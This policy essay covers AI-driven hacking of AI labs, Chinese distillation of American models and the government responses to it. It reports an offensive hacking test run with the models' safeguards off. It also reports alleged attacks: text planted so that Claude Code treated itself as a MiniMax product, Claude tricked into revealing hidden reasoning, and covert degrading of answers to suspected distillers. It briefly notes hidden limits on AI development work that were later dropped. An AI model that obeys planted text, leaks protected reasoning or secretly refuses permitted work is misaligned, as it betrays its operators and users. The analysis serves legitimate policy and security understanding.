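Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack on a lab. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The test therefore shows that a model can do the technical work of a skilled team, but not that it could avoid getting caught.

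That difference matters more than the price. Suppose each attempt on a lab has a 0.1% chance of success and a 5% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. However many attempts he can afford, his chance of succeeding before they catch him is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.05} \approx 2\%$$

The $1 million that RAND associates with a crime syndicate would buy nearly 6,000 runs at $168 each, but under these assumptions an attacker would expect to make only about 20 attempts before raising an alarm. If the lab's monitoring were so poor that each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, his chance of success would be 50%. Cheap AI hackers are therefore most dangerous to organisations that don't watch their networks closely. A real attacker can also return under another identity, so his chance of success is higher than 2%.

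Defenders can use the same models. Before releasing its best model to anyone outside, an AI lab can use it to search the lab's own network for weaknesses and then fix them. It can also have models read logs like those that overwhelmed Google's investigators in Ding's case. But finding a weakness takes less time than repairing it across thousands of machines, and some repairs break other software. A lab's suppliers and cloud companies, which may hold copies of its weights, also have to fix their own systems.

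The labs' head start may be short. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on hacking tasks, one could match the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, by about June 2027. Anyone could then remove the open-weight model's safeguards and run it without a provider watching. A state with skilled hackers may not need to wait for such a model, but with one it could attempt many more operations at once, including routine ones against labs that had not previously been worth a team's time.

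## What the American and Chinese governments have done

The American government has responded to the theft of AI secrets with prosecutions and sanctions, but to distillation mostly with warnings. Between April and September 2026, officials signed a memo, threatened sanctions and published a detailed advisory, none of which required AI companies in either country to do anything. A chip rule in November does bind companies, but it limits Chinese access to rented computing power, not to American models.

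### Warnings and rules in 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee set out part of the case in a mid-April report on how China obtains American chips and AI. According to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, the committee found that resellers provided access to American models through open-source relay programs, two of which programmers had copied and modified about 11,000 times. Many people copy code and never run it, so the figure does not show how many resellers there are. The committee called the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed", but its evidence also included Taobao listings for Claude with 50,000 transactions, which look more like ordinary retail than state strategy.

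On 23 April Michael Kratsios signed the White House memo known as NSTM-4. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists its four commitments. The government will tell American AI companies who is distilling their models and how, help the companies coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo is addressed to federal agencies and does not require them to impose penalties. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

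Lawfare, a site on law and national security, doubted that the plan would have Chinese labs "shaking in their boots". The administration was also trying to keep relations with Beijing calm. The Next Web noted that the administration published the memo three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi. In June it held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, although an interagency panel had approved the additions (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). American exporters need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to a company on that list.

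Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July renewed attention to the subject. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese model makers and put them on the Entity List, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. The Commerce Department held talks with the Chinese side in Chengdu that month.

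The warnings had no visible effect on the traffic. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, after the memo and the formal message to Beijing, though better detection may explain part of that total.

| Step in 2026 | Content | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4, 23 April | Information sharing, best practices, possible penalties | Federal agencies |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Licences for foreign users | Anthropic, until 30 June |
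| Entity List additions, June | DeepSeek and over 100 others | Nobody, since the administration held off |
| Bessent's threat, 21 July | Sanctions and Entity List entries | Nobody |
| Advisory, 8 September | Accusations against six companies, advice to providers | Nobody |
| Sanctions over the Google theft, October | Zhisuan and four other entities | Americans who might deal with them |
| Chip rule, 19 November | Licences for chips that serve Chinese companies abroad | Suppliers of advanced AI chips |

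The November rule closes a gap in the older chip limits, which stopped Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips but not from renting them in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese, much as it does under Anthropic's ownership rule.

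The Commerce Department also added licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that companies there would divert chips to China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the supplier must report the sale.

### What the September advisory alleges

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the government's most detailed public accusation on 8 September. They named six companies and listed the American models that each had allegedly distilled.

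| Company | Period | American models named | Skills or products allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Four Claude models, five GPT, two Gemini, Grok 4 | R1 and V3; legal work, writing, agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | Fable 5, GPT-4o and 16 other entries | Kimi K2 and K3; software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image creation |
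| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus, three Gemini models | M2; reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models, five from the GPT-5 family | Step 4; coding, agentic tasks |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The NSA, CISA and FBI provide some new details. They allege that MiniMax planted text in its requests to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product, and that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread sessions across them to balance the load. The agencies also describe software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one, and quality checks for signs that a provider has tampered with the answers.

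Whoever compiled the lists seems not to have checked every entry. At least three of the models listed for DeepSeek came out after its campaign supposedly ended. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could have trained on its answers without a false account or a breach of terms. It also includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for one Google model. None of this clears Moonshot of using Claude.

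The published evidence consists of these lists, a description of methods and some very rough totals. Some of it closely matches Anthropic's February post, including the detail that MiniMax moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours. But the agencies must have had other sources, because Anthropic has not accused StepFun and cannot see requests to GPT, Gemini or Grok.

The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategies. Their evidence shows heavy use but does not establish this claim. They are more cautious about Beijing, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the government could have known about the activity without directing it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI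 Models* (2026) adds that the agencies infer this awareness and do not document it.

In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80%. That seems, if anything, too low for the chance that Chinese officials knew in the summer of 2026, since the State Department had reportedly told Beijing about three of the companies in April. It is much less clear whether they knew in 2025, or knew about the false accounts.

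The agencies' recommendations to providers include watching for signs such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage, which would also help to catch resellers. They also include comparing data with other providers, cloud companies and routing services.

The most controversial measure is to alter the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. A provider might shorten the reasoning, choose a different but correct line of argument, or vary the style. The agencies want providers to keep legitimate safety researchers informed, but providers first have to recognise them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly suspected get worse answers and have no way to find out.

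That objection is strong against shorter reasoning but weaker against a change of style, which does little harm to honest customers. Three months earlier, Anthropic had abandoned its own hidden limits on AI development work after researchers protested.

### How American law fits distillation

If a lab opened 1,000 Claude accounts under false names, collected a million answers and trained a model on them, several American laws might apply, but none would cover everything it did.

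Breach of contract is the easiest claim to make, because Anthropic's terms forbid training competing models. Collecting damages is harder, because the account holder may be someone a broker recruited in Kenya, most damages are capped at a year's fees, and a lab that buys conversation logs has not accepted the terms.

The lab could also argue that copyright law overrides a private ban on reusing text. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed claims against a company that had scraped public posts, partly for that reason. Anthropic would have a better case than X did, because customers must agree to its terms before they can use Claude.

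The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not broken the act, because he was entitled to use the database even though he misused it. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers has probably broken a contract but not this law.

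A customer who secretly returns after a ban is in a worse legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held a company liable because it kept collecting data after Facebook had ordered it in writing to stop. Anthropic could strengthen a later case by sending each lab a similar written order. The alleged use of stolen payment cards would be a crime under other laws, whatever the lab did with the model's answers.

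Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Claude's ordinary answers are not secret, since Anthropic sells them to anyone who qualifies, and American law allows people to learn how a product works by studying it. Anthropic has a much stronger claim over the hidden reasoning traces, because it encrypts them and the labs allegedly tricked Claude into revealing them.

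*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) is also a precedent for protecting a large collection whose parts are public. A rival had used a program to take millions of insurance quotes from a website, and a federal appeals court held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. A million of Claude's answers are a little like those quotes, but Compulife already had a secret database, while Claude composes each answer when a customer asks.

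Copyright is the area of law that fits distillation worst. American courts require a human author, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a machine cannot be one. Anthropic's commercial terms also give customers the rights to the answers they receive, so any copyright would belong to the distiller. American labs would also be awkward plaintiffs, because they defend their own training on other people's books and articles as fair use. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

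Export law has the same problem as the June order, which is that a customer receives a model's answers and not the model itself. The November rule avoids this problem by controlling the chips and what their suppliers may use them for. But when a lab in Hangzhou reads Claude's answers, the government has no physical object to control.

A jury convicted Linwei Ding for copying Google's files, and a judge later threw out half of the convictions. The accusations of distillation, by contrast, have come in company posts, letters to Congress and government notices, where no judge tests the evidence and the accused companies cannot demand the logs. A trade secret suit over the hidden traces, combined with a computer-fraud claim over evaded bans, looks like the most promising way to get the evidence tested in court, but it would also force Anthropic to reveal some of its detection methods.

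### China's position

The Chinese government treats distillation as a neutral technique that is common across the industry. It calls the American charge a double standard, and its commerce ministry says that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

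The first point is correct but does not answer the accusation, because the American agencies accept distillation as a research technique and object to the use of false accounts and breaches of terms of service. The charge of a double standard has the same weakness when it concerns a Chinese model such as R1, whose licence allows anyone to train on its answers. The charge would be much stronger if the ministry named an American lab that had distilled a closed Chinese model against its owner's rules.

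Beijing has also officially encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Beijing is therefore unlikely to punish distillation itself, although the policy contains no instruction to open false accounts with Anthropic.

In Chengdu, however, the Chinese side was open to acting on proven theft. Beijing risks little by offering this while the Americans publish no logs, and the two sides may not agree that distillation is theft. Washington could test the offer by confidentially sharing its evidence on one campaign, preferably one that used stolen payment cards, since card fraud is also a crime in China. The risk is that the lab would learn how Anthropic caught it.

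China has promised countermeasures if the United States suppresses its companies. The state newspaper China Daily repeated the message within a week of Bessent's threat, in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). After the November chip rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would take necessary steps to protect its interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also said the rule went against understandings the two governments had reached.

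On 16 October Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover the deployment of restricted Chinese models overseas but not their use through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology that open-source releases have already made public and simplify licensing for later open-source exports.

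An American company could therefore keep sending questions to Kimi's API, and even distil from it as far as Moonshot's terms allow. Access to the next generation of open weights is uncertain, because Beijing can refuse even a simplified licence. American providers do roughly the reverse, closing their APIs to Chinese companies.

### What the main proposals would reach, and at what cost

The easiest proposal to carry out is to make it legally safer for AI companies to share data about distillers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that companies hold back because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors and they are unsure what it allows. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published a statement that sharing cybersecurity information should not normally raise antitrust problems. The Law Reform Institute, which employs the article's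 writer, has asked for a similar statement about AI.

Shared data would help against distillation and resale, where one operator spreads its requests over several providers. It would do little to stop a programmer who uses Claude Code on a private subscription, and nothing to stop an insider who copies files. Rival companies could also end up with a joint blacklist that customers cannot appeal. A rule limiting sharing to technical signs of fraud, such as reused payment details, would reduce that risk.

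A law that required providers to check their customers' identity and ownership would affect outsourcing as well as distillation. How well it worked would depend on how much an account could spend before the checks applied. At 10 cents per exchange, the middle guess, the traffic that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have cost $15 million at list price, or $5 million a month. If checks applied only to accounts that spent more than $1,000 a month, Alibaba could have avoided them by spreading this traffic evenly across 5,000 accounts, about as many as one of its pools allegedly had.

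With a limit of $100 per account, the lab would need 50,000 accounts. If the checks covered every account and brokers could recruit real people for $30 each, 50,000 recruits would cost $1.5 million, or a tenth of the list price of the answers. The lab would have to pay again whenever Anthropic closed an account. But millions of honest customers would have to hand over passports, and some would probably move to Chinese models they can use without one. Checking owners seems more worthwhile than checking faces, at least for large business accounts.

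Sanctions appeal to people who think defences alone will never make distillation unprofitable. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April, would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and the networks that supply their accounts. The government would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their assets.

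The Just Security article argues that this discretion gives Washington bargaining power. That is reasonable in theory, but the administration had already declined to list DeepSeek even though it had its own panel's votes to do so, and a threat weakens each time it isn't carried out. The required study may be the most useful part of the bill, because it would have to assess what distillation contributes to each lab's work, which the September advisory did not do.

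Some evidence suggests that an Entity List entry alone does not stop a lab from using American models or building strong ones of its own. The Commerce Department listed SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025. Anthropic alleges that both used Claude or its outputs in 2026, and Zhipu released some of the best open-weight models in the world. A listing makes it harder to buy American hardware and software, but it does little to further limit access to Claude for a lab that already uses false accounts.

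Freezing assets would hurt much more, especially for a company with as much foreign business as Alibaba. It would also hurt Americans, because sanctions could disrupt payments, hosting and licences, and companies that have built products on Kimi or Qwen would have to find out whether they could keep using them. Sanctions law exempts "informational materials", but whether model weights qualify is open to dispute. If the government wants to use sanctions, it would harm Americans least by starting with the account brokers and resale networks, since few American companies depend on them.

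Chip limits leave a lab with less computing power for the reinforcement learning that makes Claude's answers most useful, though they do not stop the lab from collecting those answers. They also restrict what a thief could do with stolen weights. IAPS wants the American government to add measures to NSTM-4 that connect distillation to chip access.

Tighter chip limits may increase outsourcing, the opposite of their intended effect. When Claude writes a lab's code, it runs on chips in Anthropic's suppliers' data centres, so a lab that is short of chips has more reason to use it. The limits also reduce American chip companies' sales and create new paperwork for data centres in five countries, most of whose customers have no connection with a Chinese lab.
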